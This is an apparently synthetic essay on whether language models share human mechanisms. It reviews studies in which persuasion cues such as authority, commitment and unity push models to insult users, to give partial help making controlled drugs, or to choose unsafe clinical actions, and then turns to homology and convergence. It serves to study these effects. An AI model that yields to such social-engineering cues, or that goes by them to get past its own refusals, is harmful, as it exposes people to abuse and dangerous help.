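# When humanlike behaviour in language models reflects shared mechanism rather than surface mimicry

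## What does it mean to ask whether a model shares a human mechanism?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Psychologists who run their standard experiments on these models often get results that look human. For example, models, like people, comply with a request more often when an expert endorses it, when they are told that others have already agreed, or when they have just agreed to a smaller request. Something like the human process might be at work inside the model, or the model might be reproducing responses that are common in its training text without that process.

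In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to insult the user, which its training discourages. The model complied 32% of the time when the user said that Jim Smith, a man with no knowledge of AI, had promised it would help, and 72% of the time when the promise was attributed to Andrew Ng, "a world-famous AI developer". The rest of the request was the same. A person who refuses an odd request on a stranger's word might also agree to it on an expert's. Meincke and colleagues call such behaviour parahuman, meaning that models act as if they had human motives. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues found that persuasion still worked, though less strongly, on three newer models that reason before they answer.

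### How a language model comes to answer

Developers build an assistant in stages, starting with pretraining. They feed a neural network an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well which token, a word or part of a word, comes next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the result as a conditional probability, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, which is the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, so a confident wrong guess is penalised far more than a hesitant one. To produce text, the program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

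This stage produces a base model, which has no particular tendency to help anyone. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers can get a rudimentary assistant from it by setting out the text as a conversation and letting the model continue the part of a character called the Assistant. In post-training, companies go further. They show the model curated examples of good answers, collect people's judgements of which replies are better, and adjust the weights to favour the preferred kind. The model can learn a reluctance to insult the user this way, for example. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter over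 a neutral core.

A model's weights stay fixed after training, so everything particular to a conversation reaches it through the prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies. The model can use only the instructions, earlier turns and retrieved documents that fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it processes at once. GPT-4o mini's only information about Andrew Ng's authority was a few words in that window and whatever pretraining had left in the weights about people like him, with no face or tone of voice to go by.

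### What counts as a mechanism

Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Their example is the heart. Its chambers contract and relax, its valves stop blood from flowing backwards, and blood moves forward only because these operations happen in the right places at the right times. A law stating how much blood leaves the heart per beat would describe the pumping but not explain it. Following the philosopher Robert Cummins, Bechtel and Abrahamsen treat the named "effects" of psychology the same way, as things to be explained. Saying that GPT-4o mini shows an authority effect therefore names a behaviour without explaining it.

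Two devices can produce the same output by different mechanisms. *On Multiple Realization* (2017), on the Blog of the APA, gives the example of a watch, which can keep time by a digital or an analogue mechanism. In a wind-up watch, a spring drives a train of gears and a swinging balance wheel releases them in even steps. In a digital watch, a battery keeps a quartz crystal vibrating and a chip counts the vibrations. The two displays would match all afternoon, but after a week in a drawer the wind-up watch would have stopped. Philosophers apply the same idea to minds and call it multiple realizability. *Multiple Realizability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that on this view a psychological kind such as pain could exist as a brain state in an animal and as an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer.

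Whether the two watches share a mechanism depends on how finely we describe them. One uses a spring and the other a crystal, but both have a steady oscillator and something that counts its oscillations. A claim that a model and a person share a mechanism also depends on the level of description. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels: the function a system computes, the steps it uses to compute it, and the physical material that carries out those steps. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, call two systems weakly equivalent if they match only in their outputs. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set a much stricter standard, which requires the same algorithm running on the same basic architecture. Richardson and colleagues think it unlikely that a brain and a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, could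 meet that standard, and they propose comparing them at a level in between.

Their own list of features at that level, which includes trial and revision over time, fits a mathematician at work better than a one-line yes-or-no answer. But the persuasion question belongs at an intermediate level too. In the Andrew Ng case, a description at that level might be that the system registers that the source is an expert, gives the source's word more weight for that reason, and changes its answer because of the added weight. A brain and a network could both do this with entirely different hardware, though it is also possible that only the brain does.

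### The rival accounts

A model shares a human mechanism when the same kind of process, at a stated level of description, produces a behaviour in both the model and people. The Harvard psychologist Mahzarin Banaji comes close to claiming this in the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, where she describes developers as building models with "separate systems of thought very much like ours", one hidden and one open to report. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, is more guarded. It credits GPT-4o with a "functional analog of humanlike selfhood" but leaves open how faithfully the model's behaviour follows the human mechanism. Such claims assume what *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) calls the cognition thesis, that cognition can arise in many structurally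 different systems if their parts are arranged in the right way. The thesis allows for a shared mechanism but gives no reason to think that any particular model has one.

*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) suggests that models do well on so many human tasks because they have found solutions to problems that living things also face. This gives some reason to expect a shared mechanism, but a different process could solve the same problem. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), which draws on research into models' internal workings, reports structures that are functionally analogous to parts of human understanding but are scattered across "a motley mix of mechanisms". In the case of persuasion, trusting experts is often a good way to get things right, and a model may have acquired a mechanism for doing so whose steps no person goes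 through.

The deflationary account is surface imitation, in which the model gives the human response because it learned in training which responses follow which words, without the process that produces that response in people. Its proponents have at least three different explanations in mind.

One alternative to a shared mechanism is recall. Textbooks and websites describe the classic experiments of social psychology and their results, so a model might recognize a known study in a prompt and repeat its outcome. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested something close to this. They gave GPT-4o abstracts of published analyses of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and then offered it a series of coin-toss bets. With no abstract, the model weighed losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. After an abstract that reported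 a human ratio of 1.96, the model's ratio was 1.79; after one that reported 1.07, it was 1.04. A written report of a bias can evidently lead a model to make biased choices. But the experiment did not test recall from training. The abstracts were in the prompt, which told the model to answer using only the information there, so following that instruction would produce much the same numbers.

A model could also imitate people without remembering any experiment. In the text that models learn from, people repeatedly defer to experts, return favours and keep their commitments, and Meincke and colleagues guess that a model learns to link each social cue with the response that usually follows it. They add that the people who rate replies during post-training tend to reward those that respect social norms. Yechiam and Tarabeih, who sum up the imitation view as "LLM see, LLM do", told GPT-4o and Alibaba's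 Qwen that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were equal in value and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. That preference reveals no liking for Tenits, since 28 Tenits are worth more than 26 Tanas, yet both models then favoured Tenits in their own choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih read this as copying without understanding. However, they did not test people, who might make the same mistake after learning that a crowd chose Tenits. The result fits a crude learned link about as well as it fits a tendency to follow the crowd that models share with people.

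The remaining explanation is that the model plays a human character. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object settles on one, but a model, they argue, produces answers that fit its earlier ones without ever choosing an object, so a user who regenerates the final reveal may get a different object. The behaviour looks like a person's but arises for a different reason. Marks and colleagues build on this idea, arguing that pretraining yields a repertoire of characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. GPT-4o mini would then have deferred to Andrew Ng because the character it was playing would plausibly do so.

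Marks and colleagues hold that a model must represent a character's beliefs, intentions and desires to predict the character's next line. A model that does this well enough may end up computing much of what the character would, which makes imitation hard to separate from shared mechanism. An actor who plays a chess master and finds the winning move has really found it, whereas an actor who weeps on cue may not be sad. It is far from obvious which of these cases is more like a model deferring to an expert.

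These accounts describe processes, and none implies that a model feels flattered or pressured. Meincke and colleagues use the word "parahuman" for systems they believe lack subjective experience. Marks and colleagues consider it highly uncertain whether AI systems have experiences, and their account does not depend on the answer.

### Why a match in behaviour is not enough

Behaviour is weaker evidence about a language model than about an animal. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, argues that this is because developers train models to reproduce the patterns of human conversation, which could explain a model's humanlike behaviour but not an animal's. The same reasoning applies to mechanism. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, add that a model can fit human data well on average and still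 fail on the contrast the original study was designed to test.

A difference in behaviour between a model and humans counts against a shared mechanism only once the experimenter has ruled out problems with the test itself. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that differences in behaviour imply different mechanisms, though it also says that similarities do not imply shared ones. Voudouris and colleagues note that dogs long seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward, until researchers noticed that the container carrying it was distracting them. Language models also make mistakes on sums with large numbers, partly because they process common strings such as "100" as single tokens, and they improve a good deal when researchers reduce that problem.

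### What depends on the answer

A company cannot test its assistant on every possible prompt before release. If models yield to persuasion through the same mechanisms as people, more than a century of social psychology can help predict how they will behave in situations nobody has tested. Otherwise, it is safe to rely on a match between model and human behaviour only under the conditions where someone has observed it.

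The model Centaur suggests that a model can predict human behaviour well without sharing the mechanism behind it. Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned it on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, and it then predicted people's behaviour in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. Richardson and colleagues report that Centaur no longer matched people when experimenters slightly reworded a task in a way that changed what it meant to them. When experimenters removed the instructions or made them misleading, Centaur often still fit people's original choices, which suggests that it had not been using the instructions' meaning.

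Suppose the promise to GPT-4o mini comes from an eminent cardiologist, but the request is still unrelated to cardiology. If the model complies through something like the human process, findings on how people treat an expert from the wrong field should predict its reply. If a different process serves the same function, those findings should predict the reply where trusting experts is useful, but become unreliable where human deference is only a quirk. A model that recalls experiments should look human on published designs and close copies of them. A model that relies on learned associations might respond to the word "eminent" and ignore the mismatch of fields, then behave differently when the same credential is described in unfamiliar words. A model that plays a character should answer as that character would, and its answers should change when the prompt assigns it a different character.

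## How strongly do persuasion techniques move models?

The comparison of Jim Smith with Andrew Ng comes from a series of experiments led from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, took part in them, and they test the seven principles of persuasion in his book *Influence*:

- Authority: people defer to credible experts and officials.
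- Commitment: people who have taken a position, or agreed to something small, try to act consistently with it.
- Liking: people prefer to cooperate with those they like, and praise or similarity encourages liking.
- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return a favour.
- Scarcity: people value something more when it is rare or about to run out.
- Social proof: people judge how to behave by looking at what others like them do.
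- Unity: people favour those with whom they share an identity, such as family members.

### The Wharton experiments

In 2025, Meincke and colleagues tested all seven principles on GPT-4o mini with two requests it usually refused: to insult the user, and to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each principle, they wrote a treatment prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that omitted or weakened it. Because a model's replies vary between runs, they ran each prompt 1,000 times, for 28,000 conversations. GPT-4o mini complied in about 33% of control conversations and 72% of treatment conversations.

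They estimated that the lift of 39 percentage points was about ten times the size of a typical effect in social science. When they added three other insults and two other drugs, the average lift fell to 28 points. They also ran a pilot with GPT-4o, a larger model. In 22 of its 49 comparisons, the pilot could not show an effect of persuasion, because the model either always complied without it or never complied at all. In the other 27, compliance rose only from 23% to 33%.

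The study that Meincke and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 has a stronger design. They used three models that reason before answering: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Every request asked for help in making a regulated substance. To avoid picking the substances by hand, they started from the US government's lists of controlled drugs and precursor chemicals and sorted the entries by pharmacological category. They then ran a pilot on every candidate, dropped those that the models always refused or always helped with, and drew one per category from the rest, which gave six substances. With three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions of each prompt, there were 252 combinations. They ran 500 conversations for each, or 126,000 in total.

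Newer models often hedge, and a yes-or-no score would miss much of this. Meincke and colleagues used three levels: refusal, partial compliance (some of the chemistry, without essentials such as quantities) and full compliance. Another language model rated the conversations. Two people independently rated a sample, which *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) puts at 70 conversations. Their ratings correlated with the model's at about 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is respectable but leaves some noise. The headline figures combine partial and full compliance, so they measure how often a model gave some help, which is more often than it gave usable instructions.

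On that measure, the models complied in 35.3% of control conversations and 51.3% of treatment conversations. The table shows compliance rates in both studies, with and without each principle.

| Principle | 2025, insult | 2025, lidocaine | 2026, six substances | Lift in 2026 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% | 36 |
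| Liking | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% | 19 |
| Unity | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% | 22 |

Meincke and colleagues also looked at each model separately. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Some increases were much larger than the averages. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance for one substance rose from 6% to 66% when the request came from a family member instead of a stranger.

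The study supports the claim that adding a social cue to a borderline request tends to make these models more compliant. The 35% and 51% do not estimate how often these models help people make drugs, because the pilot deliberately selected substances for which compliance could rise or fall.

### How much depends on the wording

The control prompts contained no deliberate persuasion, yet their compliance rates in 2026 ranged from 19% to 57%, a spread more than twice the average lift. The control prompt for social proof, at 57%, produced more compliance than the treatment prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity. Each control had to resemble its own treatment, so the controls differed in setting and format, and those incidental differences affected compliance more than most of the principles did.

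The 2025 results are more extreme. Without persuasion, GPT-4o mini explained how to make lidocaine anywhere from 1% to 100% of the time, depending on the control prompt. One control prompt for the insult request included the claim that only 8% of other models had agreed to something similar, which would be a reason to refuse for anyone inclined to follow the crowd. GPT-4o mini still complied 90% of the time, compared with 19% when the user simply asked for the insult. Something else in the prompt must have caused most of the increase, perhaps the remark that the request was part of a study.

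These caveats don't invalidate the comparison within each pair, where the two prompts are much alike, but they limit how far the result generalizes. Each rate in the 2026 column is based on 9,000 conversations, so random error is only about one percentage point, but running the same sentence thousands of times doesn't show how a different sentence would do. The 21 positive results share the same seven kinds of contrast between prompts, so they are closer to seven pieces of evidence than to 21. Meincke and colleagues report that other ways of expressing authority or scarcity gave varied results, and they warn against using their figures to rank the principles.

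A better test of a persuasion principle would use many wordings of it. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 short phrases, about 30 for each of 13 strategies that overlap with Cialdini's list. They gave five openly available models two contradictory instructions, such as to argue that remote work raises productivity and to argue that it lowers it. The instructions were harmless, so safety training was less likely to affect the results than it would be with forbidden requests. Without an added phrase, the models tried to satisfy both instructions in 75% to 97% of cases. The researchers then put a phrase in front of the second instruction and counted how often the model followed only that instruction.

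Nonsense text in the same position also changed the models' choices, which is a reason for caution about experiments without such a control. Compared with nonsense of similar length, phrases with a social meaning raised the rate of following the second instruction by between 43% and 233%, depending on the model, so the meaning of the words matters as well as their presence. Wording still made a large difference within each strategy, and parts of the strategy ranking were nearly the reverse of the Wharton order. Reciprocity ranked near the top and social proof near the bottom, whereas in the 2026 study social proof produced a lift of 19 points and reciprocity only 7.

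*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) describes an even more tightly controlled test of whether models abandon an answer under pressure. The user pushes for a particular answer in the same words in every condition, and only the opening sentence changes, for instance to an appeal to authority or to popular opinion. A condition with no opening sentence measures how far a model moves just because the user repeats the point. The Wharton experiments have no equivalent condition.

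### The commitment result

Commitment had the largest effect in both studies and is also the hardest to interpret. In the treatment condition, the model first complied with an easier request of the same kind and then received the objectionable request. The control condition included only the objectionable request.

Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, and Meincke and colleagues explain its effect on people by a wish to remain consistent. But the treatment also put a complete, compliant answer to a similar question in the model's context window. A program that predicts how a text will continue is likely to follow one detailed answer with another, whether or not anything in it corresponds to a commitment. This would be a context window effect, a shift that earlier text produces regardless of who wrote it or why. An experimenter could test the two explanations by presenting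 the same earlier exchange as the work of a different assistant. The lift should shrink if the model's own commitment matters, but mostly remain if the model is continuing a pattern. The average lift in 2026 is 16 points across all seven principles and about 12 when commitment is excluded.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine models by asking for a negative opinion about some class of real institutions, either directly or after a harmless factual question on the same topic. Answering the harmless question first lowered compliance in all nine models, by 18 points on average. An earlier cooperative turn is therefore not enough to produce the commitment effect. The earlier answer probably has to resemble the one the user wants next, which both explanations would predict.

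Jordan's main experiment tested the reverse technique, door-in-the-face, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. In a 1975 study by Cialdini and colleagues, the technique raised compliance from 17% to 50%. They attributed this to reciprocity, in which the requester's concession leads the other person to make one too. Later reviews find a reliable but much smaller effect in people. Claude Opus 5's compliance rose from 29% to 66%, and three other Anthropic models also became more compliant. Compliance fell by 16 points for GPT-5.6 sol and by 23 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

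The nine models included the three from the 2026 Wharton study, on which all seven principles had worked. Door-in-the-face lowered compliance on Claude Haiku 4.5 by 16 points and made no significant difference on GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash. The two studies used different kinds of requests, so their results do not contradict each other. But the 21 increases in compliance in the Wharton study evidently do not mean that every technique that persuades people also works on these models.

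Jordan suggests that a model tends to stick to the policy of its previous reply. After refusing to rank a whole class of institutions as objective fact, it can still offer a modest opinion without contradicting itself. This resembles a person trying to be consistent, but we would also expect it from a program trained to produce coherent text.

### Authority in clinical instructions

Authority raised compliance by 10 points in the 2026 study and by far more in 2025. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in a much larger experiment, *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*. They gave 20 models the role of a hospital staff member with four possible actions, two of them unsafe. They wrote some of the cases themselves, including dilemmas about whether to proceed without a patient's consent. For the others, they took 100 real discharge recommendations and added a request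 to do the opposite, such as skipping the recommended follow-up tests to save work.

Each case appeared in a neutral version and under six kinds of pressure modelled on Stanley Milgram's 1960s obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. The pressures were an order from a superior, an assurance that someone else would take responsibility, urgency, a threat, a statement that others had already complied, and a description of the task as an impersonal process. Omar and colleagues wrote three versions of each pressure and ran every combination ten times per model, with and without a short reminder to verify or escalate anything unsafe, which produced about 10.1 million answers.

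Without the reminder, the models chose an unsafe action in 14.3% of neutral cases and 16.0% of cases with an order from a superior. With the reminder, the figures were 8.3% and 9.6%. In the cases based on real records the rates were far higher, but the gap was still only about four points, 44.4% against 48.6% without the reminder. (The paper's overall rates, 16.6% without the reminder and 10.1% with it, lie outside the ranges it gives for the separate conditions, so the exact levels are uncertain.)

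Omar and colleagues emphasise that authority ranked first in both sets of cases, and they conclude that models show "consistent obedience to unsafe instructions". The ranking was consistent, but almost nine-tenths of the unsafe choices under authority would have occurred at the neutral rate anyway, and a one-sentence reminder changed the models' behaviour several times as much as a superior's order did. The pattern looks more like a general readiness to follow the prompt, with a little added deference to rank. No clinicians took part, so we don't know whether they would show a larger or smaller difference on these cases.

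### Newer models

Companies have since replaced the models in the Wharton studies with stronger ones. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested several of the replacements, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5. It also tested two families of open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. Some models ran with more than one reasoning setting, for a total of twelve configurations.

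The model played an auditor who had to make estimates, such as how much a manufacturer should set aside for bills that customers would never pay. After it gave a figure, a critic told it, without offering evidence, that the figure was too high or too low. The critic was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer. The control was a neutral request to confirm or revise the figure. Wang measured how far the estimate moved as a percentage of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's expectation.

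The partner's unsupported disagreement moved the estimate significantly more than the control in nine of the twelve configurations. The extra movement varied widely between models. It was about 1% of the gap for GPT-6 Astra (not significant), 5% for Opus 5.5, 24% for Sonnet 5.5 and 67% for Gemma 4 with reasoning on. Current models can therefore still be susceptible, although some show little susceptibility on this task.

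The models' responses depended on who was pressing them, but not in the way a simple link between status and agreement would predict. In Opus 5.5 and four of the five GPT-6 configurations, Wang could not distinguish the partner's influence from that of a colleague of equal rank. The reviewer from another firm had about as much influence as the colleague. The client's financial officer, who stood to gain from a lower figure, never got a GPT-6 model, Opus or Sonnet to lower its estimate. These models sensibly gave more weight to critics who had no stake in the result.

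The GPT-6 models and Opus often raised an estimate when a critic called it too low, but almost never reduced one that a critic called too high. They moved towards caution, whereas the human auditors in the classic experiments gave way towards approving the accounts. A hint of promotion or a job offer reduced yielding, though one might expect the opposite, and the models often described the hint as a threat to their independence. Both hints also praised the model's work, which may account for some of the reduction in the GPT-6 and larger Claude models. If so, praise had the opposite effect to the one the liking principle predicts. Wang had no human group on the same task, so the comparison with auditors relies on earlier studies with different materials.

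### What the authors' explanation leaves open

In 2025, Meincke and colleagues proposed that persuasion works on models through learned patterns reinforced by human feedback, and they used this explanation to derive a prediction for each principle. They reasoned that titles and credentials often come shortly before words of acceptance, and that praise often comes before a request that someone grants, so either cue might make the model's next words more likely to be compliant.

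This is a reasonable account of where the tendency came from, but it leaves open what the model does in response to the cue. A direct link from credentials to agreement would be surface imitation, while weighing a claim by its source's reliability might be a shared mechanism. Pretraining would favour both, because both help predict how people answer experts, and a person rating replies would see the same polite, cooperative answer either way. People also learn much of their deference from watching others.

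The word "parahuman" also leaves open whether the models imitate people or share a mechanism with them. The 2025 paper's phrase "closely mimic human motivation and behavior" suggests imitation, and Dolan quotes two of the researchers as saying that the models' cognitive processes are very different from ours. But Meincke and colleagues also suggest that parts of human social cognition might emerge from statistical learning, without consciousness or a biological brain, which is much closer to a shared mechanism.

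In their 2026 study, Meincke and colleagues found that persuasion still worked on models that reason before answering, and inferred that the susceptibility lies in patterns absorbed during training and not in explicit reasoning. The experiment cannot show this, because all three models had reasoning switched on in every condition. The persuasive cue might have worked through the reasoning, or the reasoning might have weakened the cue's effect.

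Average compliance rates are a poor guide to the process behind compliance, and the cases where a technique fails are more informative. For example, Dolan reports that compliance drops when a model recognises a tactic. Another finding is that a survey of people sways a model while a survey of AIs does not.

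## Can a machine's trait be homologous to a human one?

People and chimpanzees both show fear, and birds and bats both fly. The resemblance in fear is a much better guide to what goes on inside the animals, because people and chimpanzees inherited fear from a common ancestor, while birds and bats evolved flight separately. The origin of a language model's deference to experts might likewise reveal something about how it works.

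### Homology and analogy

The anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue in 1843 as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". By this definition a human arm and a whale's flipper are the same organ, even though people use their arms to throw and whales use their flippers to steer. An analogue is a part that does the same job as a part of another animal, whether or not it is the same organ. Griffiths, in *Evo-Devo Meets the Mind*, points out that anatomists agreed about many homologies before they agreed on an explanation. Owen attributed them to ideal body plans called archetypes, and the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer attributed them to potentials shared by animals' eggs. Darwin's explanation, which prevailed, was that homologous parts are modified versions of one part in a common ancestor.

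Biologists now usually define a homologous trait by Darwin's explanation for it, as one that two species share because both inherited it from a common ancestor. An analogous trait is similar in two species because each acquired it separately under similar demands, a process called convergent evolution.

Biologists cannot examine most of these ancestors, so they judge homology by criteria that the zoologist Adolf Remane codified in 1952 (explained in Ereshefsky, 2007, *Psychological categories as homologies*). Two bones are probably homologous if they occupy the same position relative to their neighbours, even when they differ in size and shape. A shared trait is better evidence of homology if it is complex and distinctive, because it is then less likely to have evolved twice. A series of intermediate forms connecting the two versions of a trait is also evidence.

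The forelimbs of birds and bats do well on these criteria. In both animals, one bone in the upper arm leads to two in the forearm, then to a wrist and fingers, and fossils connect the bird's limb with the forelimbs of dinosaurs. But the last common ancestor of birds and bats had four legs and could not fly. Flight evolved later and separately, with feathers along the arm in birds and skin stretched across lengthened fingers in bats. Bird and bat wings are therefore homologous as forelimbs but analogous as wings, so a question about homology is incomplete unless it specifies the level.

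Structures that look very different in distantly related animals can depend on the same inherited genetic machinery, as McCune and Schimenti explain in *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* (2012). Biologists call this deep homology, a term from Neil Shubin, Cliff Tabin and Sean Carroll. A mouse's eye has a single lens and a fly's eye has hundreds of small units, but versions of one gene, Pax6, regulate the development of both. *Primer and interviews* describes an experiment in which researchers switched on the mouse gene in fly tissue that would not normally form an eye, and extra fly eye units grew there. According to *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, a common explanation is that the shared ancestor had some simple precursor, perhaps a type of cell, and that complex organs later evolved from it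 in separate lineages.

### From bodies to minds

Ethologists apply Remane's criteria to animal behaviour as well as to bones. Ereshefsky reports that two species of Tilapia, a group of fish, wag their tails in ways that look different, but ethologists treat the movements as homologous because they come at the same point in the courtship ritual. For behaviour too, homology depends on the level of comparison. Some related grasshopper species have homologous songs but produce them differently. One rubs its forewings with its legs, and another rubs its legs with its mandibles.

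Many philosophers of mind classify mental states without considering ancestry. According to functionalism, a state is pain or fear because of the role it plays in connecting what happens to an animal with what the animal does. Griffiths objects that psychologists want to discover mechanisms, and that categories based on function are a poor guide to them.

He calls his reasoning the argument from causal depth. A function constrains a trait only as far as the function requires. Suppose two animals have separately evolved ways of spotting predators. Both must trade missed predators against false alarms, and we might expect either animal to miss more predators while busy with something valuable, such as feeding. But we could infer almost nothing from this about the computations involved, and even less about the nerve cells that perform them. Offspring, by contrast, resemble their parents in structure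 as well as function, including in ways that nobody has examined yet. Fear in people and fear in chimpanzees descend from the same ancestral trait, so a neuroscientist can reasonably expect similar processing in similar parts of the brain. Joseph LeDoux's influential account of fear in the human brain rests largely on work with rats.

Aerodynamics explains why wings are light and rigid, but it doesn't explain why birds have one pair while insects typically have two. Ereshefsky explains this difference by ancestry, since bird wings evolved from a pair of dinosaur forelimbs and insect wings evolved from the gills of many-segmented crustaceans.

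Griffiths accepts that inferences from homology sometimes fail, as the grasshoppers show. *Defining Vision* (Matthen, 2007) describes another way they can fail. Birds and mammals inherited their visual systems from a common reptilian ancestor. Early mammals became nocturnal and lost most of their colour vision. Some primates later regained it, apparently because it helped them spot red and orange fruit among green leaves. Birds kept their colour vision, which became adapted to life in the air. A researcher who knew only that pigeons and people have related visual systems might wrongly assume that they use colour in the same way. Shared ancestry supports a guess about mechanism only at the level where the ancestor already had the trait.

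### The case for convergence

Language models share no ancestor with people, so on the ordinary biological definition a model's deference to experts cannot be homologous to ours. The obvious alternative is that it is analogous. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) recommends treating psychological traits in models in roughly this way. For instance, when a model writes hesitantly and in negative language, researchers can study a computational analogue of anxiety without assuming that the model has the bodily response to threat that accompanies anxiety in people.

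Analogous traits can still have similar mechanisms when a problem has few good solutions. Western scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when, and they stop looking for worms that will have spoiled. Cuttlefish appear to remember their meals in a similar way, although their lineage split from that of vertebrates more than 550 million years ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* suggests that, if both animals do have this kind of memory, it may have evolved twice in response to varying food supplies. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* lists learning from a few examples and some logical reasoning among the abilities on which models and people may have converged.

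Linguists disagree about how much of this convergence to expect. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) defends the expectation that models and people will arrive at similar mechanisms for language. It responds to criticism from the linguist Philip Resnik, who compares models to boxes belonging to aliens and asks why anyone would expect such a box to work like the human mind. The paper welcomes the comparison as fair, but cites research that has found parallels between the structures linguists propose and those that develop inside trained networks.

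Whichever side is right about grammar, the case for convergence is weaker for persuasion. A person deciding whether to follow a stranger's advice must judge whom to trust, and may suffer for getting it wrong. In pretraining, a model is penalised only for predicting text badly, so whether an expert in the passage was right matters only if it affects what the writer wrote next. Rewards for correct answers in post-training bring the two problems closer together, but rewards for pleasing a human rater don't necessarily do so. Even where the problems do coincide, we can use Griffiths's argument to predict only the features that all good solutions would share, such as more trust in more reliable sources.

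### Do models and brains represent language alike?

Comparisons between models' internal activity and human brain activity bear more directly on convergence. In a typical study, people read or listen to a text while a scanner records activity in their brains. Researchers run the same text through a model and record its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes. They then try to predict the signal at each location in the brain from a weighted sum of the activations:

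$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_j w_{vj}\,h_j(t)$$

Here $h_j(t)$ is the model's $j$-th activation at time $t$, $w_{vj}$ is the weight researchers fit to that activation for brain location $v$, and $\hat{y}_v(t)$ is the predicted signal. The brain score is usually the correlation between the predicted and measured signals on passages not used to fit the weights.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that such predictions worked in three languages. They worked in the classical language areas, other parts of the cortex and structures beneath it. This similarity is substantial, and it was not limited to one kind of model.

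The paper then tests two explanations for the match. If brains and models matched because both predict upcoming words, a layer's brain score might vary with surprisal, the measure of prediction error that pretraining minimizes. If they matched because both compress information, the score might vary with intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent ways a layer's activity varies. Neither measure reproduced the pattern of scores across layers. The paper suggests that the scores mostly reflect stable relations between word meanings, which persist as text passes through the network, and calls the match "less informative about shared computational mechanisms" than researchers had supposed. For example, a system that represents "doctor" and "nurse" as similar could score well regardless of how it used a doctor's advice.

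Other work is more favourable to convergence. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) argues that models and brains go through partly similar sequences of processing, though it used magnetic brain recordings from only three people. However, *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) reports that the match depends on the model's training data, not on how similar languages are in structure. Convergent evolution requires two lineages to arrive at a trait independently. If a model matches a brain best in the languages it was trained on most, some of the resemblance may come from the human text.

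All of this concerns how people understand language. A similar representation of the word "expert" would be equally useful to a system that weighs an expert's reliability and to one that agrees whenever an expert appears.

### Copying as a kind of inheritance

Models did not acquire their humanlike behaviour independently of people, so "analogous" is an awkward description of it. Animals also inherit behaviour by means other than genes. In the early twentieth century, some Eurasian blue tits discovered how to open milk bottles, and the habit spread as other birds fed near them and watched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such transmission soft inheritance, and notes that researchers can study it with some of the methods they use to study biological evolution.

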